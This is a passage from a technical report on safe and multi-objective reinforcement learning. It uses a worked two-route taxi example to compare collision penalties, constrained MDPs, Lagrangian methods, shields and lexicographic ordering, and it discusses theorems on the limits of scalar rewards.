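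These are good reasons to record harm separately from earnings, but they would hold even if one reward could express every requirement. A list of rewards does not make an agent safe by itself, since a list with entries for fares and travel time can omit collisions just as a single reward can. Vamplew and colleagues accept that their approach would not guarantee control over a superhuman system, and that a single reward is enough for some abilities, such as imitation.

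In the title of a follow-up post, *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) narrowed the claim to general intelligence that shares human aims. Silver and Sutton returned to rewards in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) and suggested letting user feedback adjust the reward over time. This partly addresses the worry about the first attempt, but the agent still maximises a single number.

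### Collision avoidance on its own

A reward can express the aim of colliding as rarely as possible. Geibel and Wysotzki's cost signal, with its sign reversed, gives −1 for a collision that ends the episode and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the policy with the highest return is the one that collides least.

A similar reward covers the requirement that the taxi reach its goal without colliding. If the taxi gets +1 at the goal and a collision ends the episode with nothing, the expected return equals P(no collision until goal). A policy that maximises this return will achieve a probability of at least 0.99 if any policy can. Even the fuel requirement can be expressed this way. The taxi gets +1 when it completes its second job, and the episode ends with nothing if it ever has fewer than 4 units of fuel while carrying a passenger. The state only has to include the fuel level, the passenger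 and the number of completed jobs.

Gross notes that, for properties of this kind, some policy that depends only on the current state and never chooses at random achieves the highest possible probability of satisfying them. For each such requirement, there is therefore a reward whose best policy satisfies it whenever any policy can, so the strongest claim from Gross and Spieker goes too far for these requirements taken one at a time.

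These rewards leave out income. Under the −1 reward, the taxi has no reason to leave its parking space, and under the +1 reward, it would make a very long detour to lower its risk from 0.0010 to 0.0009. An owner is more likely to want as much income as possible within a limit on collisions.

### A limit on collisions together with fares

The example is again the two-route taxi, with the author's own arithmetic and no discounting. The fast route earns 14 and has a collision probability of $p = 0.01$, while the slow route earns 10 and has no risk of collision. The trip continues after a collision. The owner allows an average of at most 0.002 collisions per trip.

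If the taxi takes the fast route on a share $q$ of its trips, it averages $0.01q$ collisions and earns $10 + 4q$ per trip. The limit allows $q$ up to 0.2, so the best policy takes the fast route on 20% of trips and earns 10.8 per trip.

Now replace the limit with a collision penalty $c$. The average return becomes

$$10 + q\,(4 - 0.01c).$$

This rises with $q$ when $c$ is below 400, so the taxi always takes the fast route, and falls with $q$ when $c$ is above 400, so the taxi never takes it. At exactly 400 every mix earns 10, so the 20% policy ties with all the others, and no penalty makes it the only best policy.

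No reward for single trips can make taking the fast route 20% of the time the only best choice. Under any such reward, the fast route has some average total $F$ and the slow one $S$, so a taxi that takes the fast route on a fraction $q$ of trips averages $S + q(F - S)$. Bonuses for careful driving or penalties for near misses change $F$ and $S$, but the average is still a straight line in $q$. It is highest at $q = 0$ or $q = 1$ unless $F = S$, in which case every mix does equally well.

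In this example the failure reduces income but not safety. A designer who sets the penalty just above 400 gets a taxi that never collides but earns 0.8 less per trip than the limit would allow, about 7% of the income. The loss can be much larger. If the slow route has a collision probability of 0.008, the taxi still switches straight from speeding to parking as the penalty rises. Under a limit of 0.008, the owner then gets either a taxi that breaks the limit or one that earns nothing, depending on the penalty.

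The best policy under an average limit can also look strange. With that riskier slow route, the taxi does best by speeding on 80% of trips and refusing the other 20%, which earns 11.2 and averages exactly 0.008 collisions. The limit of 0.002 in the original example still lets the taxi take the fast route through the dangerous junction on a fifth of trips. Each of those trips exposes the passenger and everyone at the junction to a risk of 0.01, five times the limit. An owner who wants no single trip to be riskier than 0.002 must rule out the fast route, which a penalty above 400 does in the original example.

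If no trip may have a risk above 0.008, the owner of the taxi with the riskier slow route wants it to take that route every time, but no collision penalty produces this. The slow route lies in what Vamplew and colleagues call a concave region of the Pareto frontier, where no weighted sum of the objectives favours it. A reward with no collision penalty and a bonus of 5 for taking the slow route would work, because it raises that route's value from 10 to 15, above the fast route's 14. However, the designer has to know that the slow route is the right choice before writing this reward.

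### What the theorems mean by "express"

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some reward. They say that asking whether a reward can express a task becomes rather trivial if "expressing" it only means making the desired policy optimal.

They therefore set a stricter test, under which a reward expresses a task only if it ranks all policies, including the bad ones, as the owner would. Their reason is that in a complex world no learner is likely to find the best policy, so the reward has to correctly rank the imperfect policies that training produces.

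Under this test, they prove that if a single reward can reproduce a ranking based on several objectives, a weighted sum of those objectives can too. The discount factor is fixed, and the rewards are *Markovian*, meaning they depend only on the current state and action. The result resembles Harsanyi's theorem in economics, which derives a group's preferences as a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

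In the two-route taxi example, no single reward can express the owner's safety limit. As $q$ rises to 0.2, the owner likes the mix of routes more because income grows. Above 0.2, the owner likes it less as $q$ rises because the taxi breaks the limit by more. The return under any reward is a straight line in $q$, so it cannot rise and then fall. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward can express a limit combined with a separate reward, except in degenerate cases where every policy meets the limit, no policy does better than the limit, or fares and safety rank all policies identically.

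Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, come from the other direction and ask what a person's preferences must be like for a reward to express them. The preferences are between lotteries over histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does. Their theorem is that a Markovian reward exists exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms:

- *Completeness.* The person can compare any two lotteries, even if only to call them equally good.
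- *Transitivity.* Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Independence.* Someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C.
- *Continuity.* If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference.* Putting the same event in front of A and B multiplies the difference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that event.

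The last axiom is new, and the other four are the standard ones that von Neumann and Morgenstern used to derive expected utility. The discount factor in this theorem may vary between events.

Bowling and colleagues mention an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use. They then use an abstract example to show that constrained MDPs can violate both the independence and continuity axioms. The two-route taxi example also violates both axioms.

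The owner prefers "always slow" to "always fast", because "always fast" breaks the limit. If 80% of the trips in each policy are replaced with slow ones, "always slow" is unchanged and earns 10, while "always fast" becomes the 20% policy, which meets the limit and earns 10.8. The owner now prefers the 20% policy. Adding the same slow trips to both policies has reversed the preference, which violates independence.

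The owner's preferences violate continuity, which requires some gamble between the best and worst policies to be exactly as good as the middle one. The owner ranks the 20% policy above "always slow", and "always slow" above "always fast". If a gamble between the 20% policy and "always fast" has any chance of "always fast", it exceeds the limit and ranks below "always slow". Without that chance, it is the 20% policy, which ranks above "always slow", so no gamble is exactly as good as "always slow".

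A single reward's inability to express a limit on collisions can be seen as a weakness of rewards or as a peculiarity of limits. Under a limit of 0.002, the owner gives an extra collision no weight until the limit is reached, and beyond it no amount of income can make up for another collision. A penalty gives every collision the same weight, which seems closer to what the owner means if they care about the people the taxi might hit. A limit makes more sense when it comes from outside, for example as a condition of the taxi's licence, or when nobody is willing to put a price on a collision.

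### Safety first

Vamplew and colleagues' other example was a strict order of priority, in which fares decide only between equally safe policies. In a finite MDP, a large enough penalty does make the right policy come out best. The argument here is the author's own, and it assumes that earnings are finite and that neither fares nor collisions are subject to discounting. Only finitely many policies take one fixed action in each state, and choosing at random between them cannot raise the best return. Among these policies, let $\delta$ be the gap between the lowest expected number of collisions per trip and the next lowest, and let $D$ be the largest difference in earnings. A policy outside the safest group pays at least $c\delta$ more in penalties and gains at most $D$ in fares, so any

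$$c > \frac{D}{\delta}$$

rules it out. All the safest policies pay the same expected penalty, so fares decide between them, as the owner wanted. For the two-route taxi $D = 4$ and $\delta = 0.01$, which gives the familiar threshold of 400.

Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward can express strict priority, except in degenerate cases, but their result is again about the whole ranking of policies. Suppose the taxi can also take a perfectly safe detour of 14 steps that earns 6. A safety-first owner would prefer a taxi that always takes the detour to one that takes the slow route but speeds on one trip in 100. Under a penalty $c$, the occasional speeder earns $10.04 - 0.0001c$, so the reward ranks the detour higher only if $c$ is above 40,400. If the taxi speeds on one trip in 10,000, $c$ must be above four million. No finite penalty is large enough for every such comparison, although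 any penalty above 400 makes "always slow" the best policy.

The difference matters when training stops early. At $c = 500$, a learner that had found only the detour policy and the policy that occasionally speeds would keep the one that speeds. Many owners would probably make the same choice, because the detour gives up about four points of income on every trip to prevent one collision in 10,000 trips. Strict priority is very demanding, and few people who say "safety first" would apply it to such small differences in risk.

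The finite argument also fails when the taxi can vary its behaviour smoothly, because there may be no next-safest policy and hence no gap $\delta$. Suppose that driving at speed $v$ above a crawl, with $v$ between 0 and 1, adds $v$ to the earnings and $0.01v^2$ to the collision probability. With a collision penalty $c$ of at least 50, the reward is highest at $v = 50/c$. At $c = 500$ this speed is 0.1, which adds 0.0001 to the collision probability. Raising the penalty brings the taxi as close to the safest speed, $v = 0$, as the owner likes, but no finite penalty makes it choose exactly that speed.

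### What memory can repair

A Markovian reward fails to express some requirements only because the state omits something that happened earlier. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study finite worlds and deterministic policies. In one kind of task they consider, the reward must make every policy in an acceptable set optimal and every other policy worse. They prove that for some sets, no reward can do this. In one example, an agent in a grid may move in any direction but must then always keep to it.

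In a taxi version, a road has two stretches, and the taxi can safely keep left on both or right on both, but switching sides between them is dangerous. If the state does not record which side the taxi used before, a reward that makes both conventions optimal must make left and right equally good on each stretch, so switching is also optimal. The designer can avoid this by rewarding only one convention, such as keeping left, or by recording the previous side in the state and penalising a change.

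Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method for finding a suitable reward for a given finite world, or correctly reporting that none exists. They tested it on random sets of acceptable policies in small worlds, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. Random sets are unlike most safety requirements, so these results are little guide to how often taxi designers would face this problem.

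Another of their experiments is closer to safety. The agent moved through a grid with a goal and a fire, slipping sideways 35% of the time, and only two extremely cautious policies counted as acceptable. Beside the fire, these policies move at right angles to the obvious direction and rely on slips to make progress. The usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire favoured other policies, but the method found a single reward that made the cautious ones optimal, and an agent trained on it quickly learned one of them.

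Bowling and colleagues explain that if preferences satisfy the first four axioms, a reward that may depend on the whole history can always express them, because the reward for each step can equal the resulting change in utility. Letting the reward depend on history therefore solves the problem when preferences violate only the fifth axiom. It cannot make a reward reproduce the taxi owner's full ranking under an average limit, because that ranking violates independence and continuity, two of the first four axioms.

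A reward can still make the desired policy optimal if the state includes memory, such as a trip counter. The designer can then set the penalty at 300 on every fifth trip and 500 on the others. The fast route averages 11 on the fifth trip and 9 on the rest, against 10 for the slow route, so the taxi takes the fast route on exactly one trip in five. But the designer has to work out the 20% before writing the reward.

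Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues automate this step in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They present a constrained problem whose best policy cannot be found by maximising any weighted sum of rewards. The usual methods, which adjust the weights during training, also fail on it. They instead add the weights to the state and let them keep changing while the agent acts, and they prove that the resulting actions come from the optimal policy.

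As a rough illustration, suppose the taxi's penalty starts at 399, rises by 8 after each fast trip and falls by 2 after each slow one. These changes are proportional to how far each route's risk is above or below 0.002. The taxi takes the fast route when the penalty is 399, which raises it to 407. Four slow trips bring it back to 399 and the cycle repeats, so one trip in five is fast. The taxi needs the rule for adjusting the penalty as well as the reward, because that rule contains the figure 0.002.

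A limit that applies to every shift is easier to express than a limit on the average across shifts. If a taxi may brake hard at most three times per shift, the state can include a count and the reward can penalise the fourth time. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) does this by adding the running total to the state and penalising the agent once it exceeds the limit. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method by Sootla and colleagues that sets the reward to minus infinity at that point, with the aim of meeting the limit with probability 1. The 2026 paper's own method keeps the adjustment to the reward bounded, which its proofs require. This kind of limit would be a poor way to control collisions, because a taxi allowed two per thousand trips would earn most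 by speeding until it had hit two people and then driving slowly.

Satisfying a preference about risk can also require memory. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the objective is the average total minus a large enough multiple of its variance, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first number, so that the total is always 1. A policy that cannot remember the first number cannot do this, but adding that number to the state solves the problem. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markovian reward has a return that is a risk-averse version of another reward's return across all possible histories. Silver and colleagues say that a reward can represent risk-averse preferences, but their definition lets the reward depend on the whole history, so this result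 does not quite refute their claim.

### What depends on knowing the streets

Skalse and Abate also consider *modal* tasks, which are instructions about what an agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". In any one known environment, an ordinary reward can express such a task, for instance by penalising every street from which the taxi could not get back. No single reward can express it in all environments, unless the task does not actually depend on what the agent could do.

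One suggestion is to tell an agent to avoid states from which it could quickly enter an unsafe one. A simulator may understate the danger, and this wider margin would still protect the agent on a real road. A penalty for the collision alone gives no such margin if the simulator wrongly shows the street to be safe.

Abel and colleagues prove that, for some of the tasks they study, a suitable reward exists for each of two environments separately, but no single reward works in both. A fixed collision penalty has the same problem even with a simple rule, such as taking the quicker route whenever its collision probability is at most 0.005. Suppose the quicker route saves four steps at a risk of 0.006 in one town and one step at a risk of 0.004 in another, while the slower routes are safe. The taxi should refuse the first route, which requires a penalty above 667, and take the second, which requires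 a penalty below 250. The designer therefore has to set a different penalty in each town, even though the risk limit is the same.

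## What surveys of safe and multi-objective reinforcement learning propose

A designer with a risk limit in mind would rather state the limit once than work out a new penalty for each town. Researchers have developed many methods for this, and several surveys compare them. The surveys are good evidence of what researchers regard as the problem and which remedies exist, but not of how often rewards fail, because they cover papers about safety methods and don't sample the reward functions people use. The closest thing to a count is a remark in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, given without figures, that most applications of reinforcement learning are simulations that take no account of safety.

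The surveys also build on each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026), for instance, repeats the classification that García and Fernández published in 2015. It divides methods into those that change the optimality criterion, which defines what counts as the best policy, and those that keep the criterion but change how the agent explores while it learns.

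### Changing what counts as the best policy

The usual criterion is to maximise expected return, $\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[R]$, where $R$ is the return and $\pi$ the policy. The two-route taxi example illustrates the alternatives. As before, the calculations are this report's own. The fast route earns 14 with a collision probability of 0.01, the slow route earns 10 with no risk, and a trip continues after a collision.

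The *worst-case criterion* ranks policies by the worst thing that can happen under them:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{w \in \Omega_\pi} R(w),$$

where $\Omega_\pi$ contains every trip that is possible under policy $\pi$. With a collision penalty of 500, the worst fast trip earns −486 and the worst slow trip earns 10, so the slow route is best. But if the slow route has a collision probability of just 0.0001, its worst trip earns −490, and the fast route now has the better worst case. The criterion ignores probabilities, so it can't distinguish a risk of one in 100 from a risk of one in 10,000. Parking, with a worst case of 0, beats both.

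García and Fernández consider this criterion too restrictive in general. They report that Gaskett (2003) tested it in a grid with a cliff and found that its extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Heger's alternative is to ignore outcomes rarer than a chosen probability. If that probability is 0.001, the slow route's crash is ignored but the fast route's still counts, so the slow route is best again. Kushwaha and colleagues describe another alternative, conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. The worst 5% of trips average −86 on the fast route and 9 on the slow one, so the slow route is also best by this measure.

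The *risk-sensitive criterion* keeps the average but adjusts it for risk. One form uses an exponential function:

$$\max_\pi\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[e^{\beta R}\right], \qquad \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[e^{\beta R}\right] \approx \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] + \frac{\beta}{2}\operatorname{Var}_\pi[R].$$

The approximation holds for small $\beta$, and a negative $\beta$ penalises variability. (García and Fernández give the opposite sign in their definition, but the negative sign follows from the formula.) At a collision penalty of 300, the fast route averages 11, which is higher than the slow route's average. With $\beta = -0.003$, the fast route's value falls to about 9.2, which is lower than the slow route's.

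A simpler form subtracts a measure of risk $\omega$ from the average, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \beta\omega$, where a positive $\beta$ now means caution. If $\omega$ is the variance, the criterion can give too little weight to rare disasters, and it also penalises unexpectedly good trips. If $\omega$ is the probability of ending in an error state, as Geibel and Wysotzki proposed, $\beta$ is equivalent to a collision penalty.

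The *constrained criterion* leaves the return alone and restricts which policies may compete:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad h_i(\pi) \le \alpha_i \ \text{ for each } i.$$

Each $h_i$ is a quantity to limit, such as the expected number of collisions, and $\alpha_i$ is its limit. García and Fernández mention that the New York State tax department deployed a system of this kind to collect taxes, with constraints from law, business needs and available staff and resources.

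The original taxi's reward omits collisions, so it earns 14 on every fast trip, whether or not it hits someone. The fast route's worst-case return is therefore 14 and its variance is 0, so the worst-case and variance-based criteria select it, just as the ordinary average does. These two criteria help only with bad outcomes that the reward records. Protecting the taxi's surroundings requires a separate record of collisions, which the error-state measure and a constraint on a cost signal both provide.

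### Harm during training

An agent that learns by trial and error may try dangerous actions. Under a common exploration rule, it takes a random action with a small probability, regardless of the risk. García and Fernández give the example of a robot helicopter, which may crash constantly under such a rule. They argue that an agent can't avoid all harm in a risky world without outside knowledge, because an agent exploring at random has to reach a bad state before it can learn that the state is bad.

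The taxi example shows how this problem differs from that of an unsafe final policy. At $p = 0.001$ and a penalty of 5,000, the taxi needed about 25,000 fast trips to get a reasonable estimate of the fast route's value. Those trips would include about 25 collisions, so about 25 people would be hit even if the taxi drove perfectly afterwards. Conversely, a taxi that trains entirely in a simulator hurts nobody while it learns, but it may learn a policy that is dangerous on a real street.

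The second family of methods in García and Fernández's survey addresses the harm an agent does while it is learning. The designer can give the agent initial knowledge, let it derive a policy from demonstrations, or provide a teacher who gives advice. The winner of a 2009 helicopter competition used the first approach, starting from neural networks that copied error-free teachers. Initial knowledge alone isn't enough, because the agent may still reach dangerous situations when it tries to improve on it. Other methods use a measure of risk to choose which actions to explore.

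Later surveys sort methods by when they make the agent safe. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists 18 algorithms that learn by interacting with the world under a limit on expected total cost. Twelve have no theoretical safety guarantee, five have one only after learning has converged, and one has a guarantee during training as well. Of the eight algorithms it lists for keeping the cost below a fixed limit at every step, seven have guarantees both during and after training.

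Such guarantees depend on assumptions, and surveys can classify the same method differently. RL-CBF, a method by Cheng and colleagues (2019), corrects the agent's actions. Wachi and colleagues credit it with safety during training, while Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, place it among the methods that aim for safety after convergence. They note that it needs a partly known model of how the system moves and well-calibrated estimates of the rest.

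An agent can also learn *offline*, from a fixed set of past data, so training itself creates no danger. Wachi and colleagues consider this promising where enough data or an accurate simulator exists. For a taxi, the data would have to include enough dangerous situations to learn from, either past accidents or near misses recorded by careful drivers.

### Limits on averages, probabilities and single steps

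"Collide rarely" can mean several different constraints. The table lists the seven that Wachi and colleagues compare, with examples for the taxi added here.

| What the constraint limits | Example |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost | On average, at most 0.002 collisions per trip |
| Expected time in unsafe states | On average, at most 0.002 steps per trip within a metre of a pedestrian |
| Probability of ever entering an unsafe state | On at most 0.2% of trips does the taxi come within a metre of a pedestrian |
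| Expected cost at each step | At each step, an average of at most 0.0002 collisions |
| Total cost, with certainty | Never more than three hard brakes in a shift |
| Cost at each step, with certainty | Never faster than 50 km/h |
| Cost at each step, with certainty and a changing limit | Never faster than the current street's speed limit |

Some of these constraints imply others. Let $U_h$ be the event that the taxi is in an unsafe state at step $h$. Then

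$$\Pr\Big[\bigcup_h U_h\Big] \le \sum_h \Pr[U_h] = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{number of unsafe steps}\big],$$

so a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps also limits the probability of ever being unsafe. The converse is false. Suppose that on one trip in 1,000 the taxi spends five steps too close to a pedestrian. The probability is 0.001, which meets a limit of 0.002, but the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.005, which exceeds it. A designer who really cares about the probability can use the easier limit on the expected number and will err on the side of caution.

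Keeping a running total, as with the three hard brakes per shift, also turns a limit on a total into a limit on each step. Without discounting, Wachi and colleagues' remaining budget at step $h$ is

$$\eta_h = \xi - \sum_{h' < h} c_{h'},$$

where $\xi$ is the total allowed and $c_{h'}$ the cost at an earlier step. The total stays within $\xi$ exactly when no step costs more than the remaining budget. For limits on averages the same device is less useful to a designer, because the permitted cost at each step then depends on the policy itself and nobody can write it down in advance.

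Constraints that must hold with certainty usually lead to more safety and less income, as Wachi and colleagues point out. Zhao and colleagues argue that collision avoidance belongs in this group. They require

$$C(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \le w$$

for every move from one state to the next, where $C$ is the cost of that move and $w$ its limit. An average limit of 0.002 permits two collisions per thousand trips by design, while this constraint permits none. The difficulty is that no policy may satisfy it. If another driver can swerve into the taxi, only constraints on things the taxi controls, such as its speed and following distance, can hold at every step.

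Many methods enforce such a constraint by adding a correction layer. The neural network proposes an action $a_{\text{old}}$, and the layer finds the closest action that passes a safety check:

$$\min_a\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - a_{\text{old}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi\big(f(s,a)\big) \le 0.$$

Here $f(s,a)$ predicts the next state and $\phi$ is a safety index that is at most 0 in acceptable states. If the network outputs 60 km/h but only speeds up to 45 km/h pass the check, the taxi drives at 45. The designer has to choose $\phi$ so that some action always leads to an acceptable next state. Otherwise, the layer could let the taxi reach a state where every action fails the check.

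The guarantee depends on how accurate $f$ is. Zhao and colleagues describe methods that need the exact equations of motion, methods that need only a simulator accurate enough to try out the next step, and methods that learn $f$ or the danger of an action from data. Recovery RL, for example, learns from past data which actions are dangerous and switches to a cautious backup policy when it detects one. It may miss some, so Zhao and colleagues regard some violations as inevitable. Another method, by Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017), starts from a policy known to be safe and explores further as it learns more. In a simulation, it improved a controller for balancing a pendulum without letting the pendulum fall.

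### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to handle a limit on expected cost is the Lagrangian method, which finds the right penalty automatically. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's expected return, $J_c(\pi)$ its expected cost and $d$ the limit. Kushwaha and colleagues start from the function

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big),$$

where the multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ is the price of a unit of cost. The method then repeats two steps:

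1. It holds $\lambda$ fixed and trains the agent on the reward $r - \lambda c$, which is an ordinary reward with a penalty of $\lambda$.
2. It measures the expected cost of the resulting policy and replaces $\lambda$ with $\lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)$, or with 0 if that is negative. The penalty rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls while there is room to spare. The step size $\alpha$ sets how fast.

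For the two-route taxi, let the limit be 0.002 collisions per trip, with $\lambda = 0$ at the start and $\alpha = 10{,}000$. The taxi first takes the fast route. Its collision rate of 0.01 is 0.008 above the limit, so $\lambda$ rises by 80. After five such rounds $\lambda$ reaches 400, where the routes tie. Suppose the taxi takes the slow route when they tie. Its collision rate is then 0.002 below the limit, so $\lambda$ falls by 20 to 380, and the taxi takes the fast route again. From then on $\lambda$ moves between 380 and 460, and the taxi takes the fast route in one round out of five.

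That is the right average, since the best policy under this limit takes the fast route on 20% of trips. The theory also gives the right income. For each $\lambda$, the highest value of $\mathcal{L}$ over all policies is

$$g(\lambda) = \max\{14 - 0.01\lambda,\ 10\} + 0.002\lambda.$$

This falls until $\lambda = 400$ and then rises. Its minimum, 10.8, equals what the best permitted policy earns. Kushwaha and colleagues call this equality strong duality and say it holds under certain conditions. In a town where the fast route's collision probability is 0.005, the same procedure would settle around $\lambda = 800$, and the designer wouldn't have to work out a new penalty.

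But the last policy can behave very differently from the average of the rounds. The taxi always speeds, with five times the permitted risk, if training stops when $\lambda$ is 380, and never speeds if it stops at 460. A smaller $\alpha$ narrows the range of $\lambda$, but the policy still switches. To get the 20% average, someone has to mix the policies or, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose, let the multiplier keep changing after training.

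The method also depends on measuring the cost. If each round has 100 trips, a taxi on the fast route has no collisions in about 37% of rounds, and the method then lowers the penalty when it should raise it. The taxi also breaks the limit throughout the first five rounds, so the method offers no protection while $\lambda$ is still rising.

A small problem with a known model can be solved exactly without these methods. Kushwaha and colleagues describe how to do this with linear programming, which treats the share of time spent on each action as the unknown. If $x_f$ and $x_s$ are the shares of fast and slow trips, the taxi's problem is to maximise $14x_f + 10x_s$ subject to $0.01x_f \le 0.002$ and $x_f + x_s = 1$. The solution is $x_f = 0.2$.

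Constraints that must hold in every state are harder for the Lagrangian method, because a single multiplier gives a unit of cost the same weight everywhere. Zhao and colleagues describe SSAC, a method in which a second neural network sets a separate multiplier for each state. They also report that standard algorithms can fail to eliminate violations even when the cost limit is zero.

Researchers have also used a separate safety cost for language models, as in *The Weakest Link*. Safe RLHF (Dai and colleagues, 2023), an earlier example, adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It uses a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. Wachi and colleagues call it a representative approach to balancing the two. Harm corresponds to the taxi's collisions, but it is much less clear-cut, and a learned model has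 to recognise it.

### Shields

A shield blocks actions that are too dangerous, regardless of their reward. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) explains how to build one. The designer supplies a model of the environment and a safety specification, such as "never collide". A program then computes the risk of every action in every state before the agent acts.

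Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write this risk as

$$\text{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\ \text{risk}(s', h-1),$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$ and $h$ is the number of steps to look ahead. The risk of a state is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from there, so the calculation assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from the next step onwards. The shield permits an action if its risk is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$.

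In their example, a vehicle is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. If the vehicle keeps its speed, it moves to position 5, and from there even braking leads to a collision within two more steps. The shield therefore permits only braking at position 3, which prevents even a first crash. With a penalty instead, the agent would learn this by crashing.

A shield can either limit the agent to a list of permitted actions or replace the agent's choice if necessary. Koenighofer and colleagues warn that replacement can interfere with learning, because the agent may attribute the reward from the substitute action to its own choice. The reward should go to the action that the vehicle carried out.

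To get an absolute guarantee of safety, Koenighofer and colleagues treat the environment as an opponent that is trying to cause a collision. The program starts with the set of collision states, then repeatedly adds every state from which the opponent can force the agent into the set, until there are no more to add. An agent that stays outside this set can always avoid a collision. If the model is correct, the guarantee holds from the first training step, even if the reward is poorly designed or the agent learns badly. The method makes the agent cautious, because the opponent may do things that real drivers almost never do. If even the safest behaviour can't rule out a collision, no such shield exists.

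A probabilistic shield permits actions with a small risk, but the total risk over a trip can exceed its limit. Koenighofer and colleagues give an abstract example that can be adapted to a taxi. The owner allows a collision probability of 0.1 per trip, each of four shortcuts carries a risk of 0.06, and all other driving is safe. The shield permits the first shortcut because the risk is below the limit. If the taxi doesn't collide, the shield calculates only the risk from then on, which is again 0.06 at the next shortcut, so it permits each one in turn. A taxi that takes all four has a collision probability of about 0.22, more than twice the limit. The shield could be made to count risks already taken, but Koenighofer and colleagues say that such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

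The calculation also has to be feasible. It can leave out features that don't affect safety, such as the taxi's destination, and current methods can handle environments with billions of states, though real applications may need far more. The designer also needs a fallback for states where every action exceeds the threshold. Rieder and colleagues permit only the least risky action there.

### Keeping several objectives apart

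Multi-objective reinforcement learning uses a separate reward for each objective, so a policy has a list of expected returns instead of a single one. For the taxi, the first entry could be income and the second the negative of the expected number of collisions. If the slow route has a collision probability of 0.008, the values are (14, −0.01) for the fast route, (10, −0.008) for the slow route and (0, 0) for parking.

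A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy is at least as good on every objective and better on one. If the taxi must do the same thing every time, all three options are Pareto-optimal. A detour with the values (6, −0.009) wouldn't be, because the slow route earns more and collides less. If the taxi can mix its choices and only averages matter, the slow route is no longer Pareto-optimal either, because a mix of speeding and refusing trips earns more at the same average risk.

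The set of Pareto-optimal policies shows the owner the available trade-offs, but someone still has to choose a policy from it. Scalarisation does this by combining the separate objectives into one number, usually a weighted sum, which brings back the collision penalty. Kushwaha and colleagues see the constrained MDP as another way of choosing a policy from the same set. They prefer it because a weighted sum needs tuning and doesn't guarantee that the policy will stay within a safety limit.

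A third method is *thresholded lexicographic ordering*. The owner ranks the objectives by importance and sets a threshold for the most important one, which here is safety. Policies that meet the threshold count as equally safe, and the taxi follows whichever of them earns the most. With a threshold of 0.008 collisions per trip, parking and the slow route qualify but the fast route doesn't, so the taxi takes the slow route, which earns more than parking. No collision penalty can produce this choice. With a threshold of 0, only parking qualifies, so the taxi parks.

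The ordering also selects an option when none meets the threshold. If the taxi isn't allowed to refuse trips and the threshold is 0.005, a constrained MDP has no solution, while the ordering selects the slow route because it is the safer of the two. An owner might still prefer the constrained MDP, because its lack of a solution makes it obvious that the taxi shouldn't be on those streets.

### Hazards that nobody specified

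To use a cost signal, a constraint or a shield, someone has to say what counts as unsafe. A designer who forgot collisions when writing the reward could forget them again when writing the constraint. If they remembered, they could often have added a penalty to the reward instead. So using a constraint may seem only to change where the designer can forget collisions.

A constraint that covers only some collisions can make collisions more likely overall. Suppose the cost signal records collisions with vehicles but not with cyclists, and the limit is 0. A main road earns 14 with a 0.01 probability of hitting a car, a cycle street earns 12 with a 0.02 probability of hitting a cyclist, and a quiet road earns 10 with no collision risk. The constraint makes the taxi switch from the main road to the cycle street, which doubles its total collision probability while its recorded cost is 0.

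Koenighofer and colleagues write that if the model wrongly labels a state as harmless, the shield won't keep the agent out of it. They add that a shield can't ensure that a vision system recognises an object correctly. Even a perfect shield could therefore let a taxi drive into a person whom the camera has classified as a shadow.

A shield still depends on a correct model when that model is generated automatically. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a workflow for grid worlds. One command generates the model from the simulator, and users don't need to write or inspect it. This avoids mistakes in copying the simulator by hand and makes shields much easier to try. But a hazard missing from the simulator will also be missing from the model, and a user who never looks at the model is less likely to notice.

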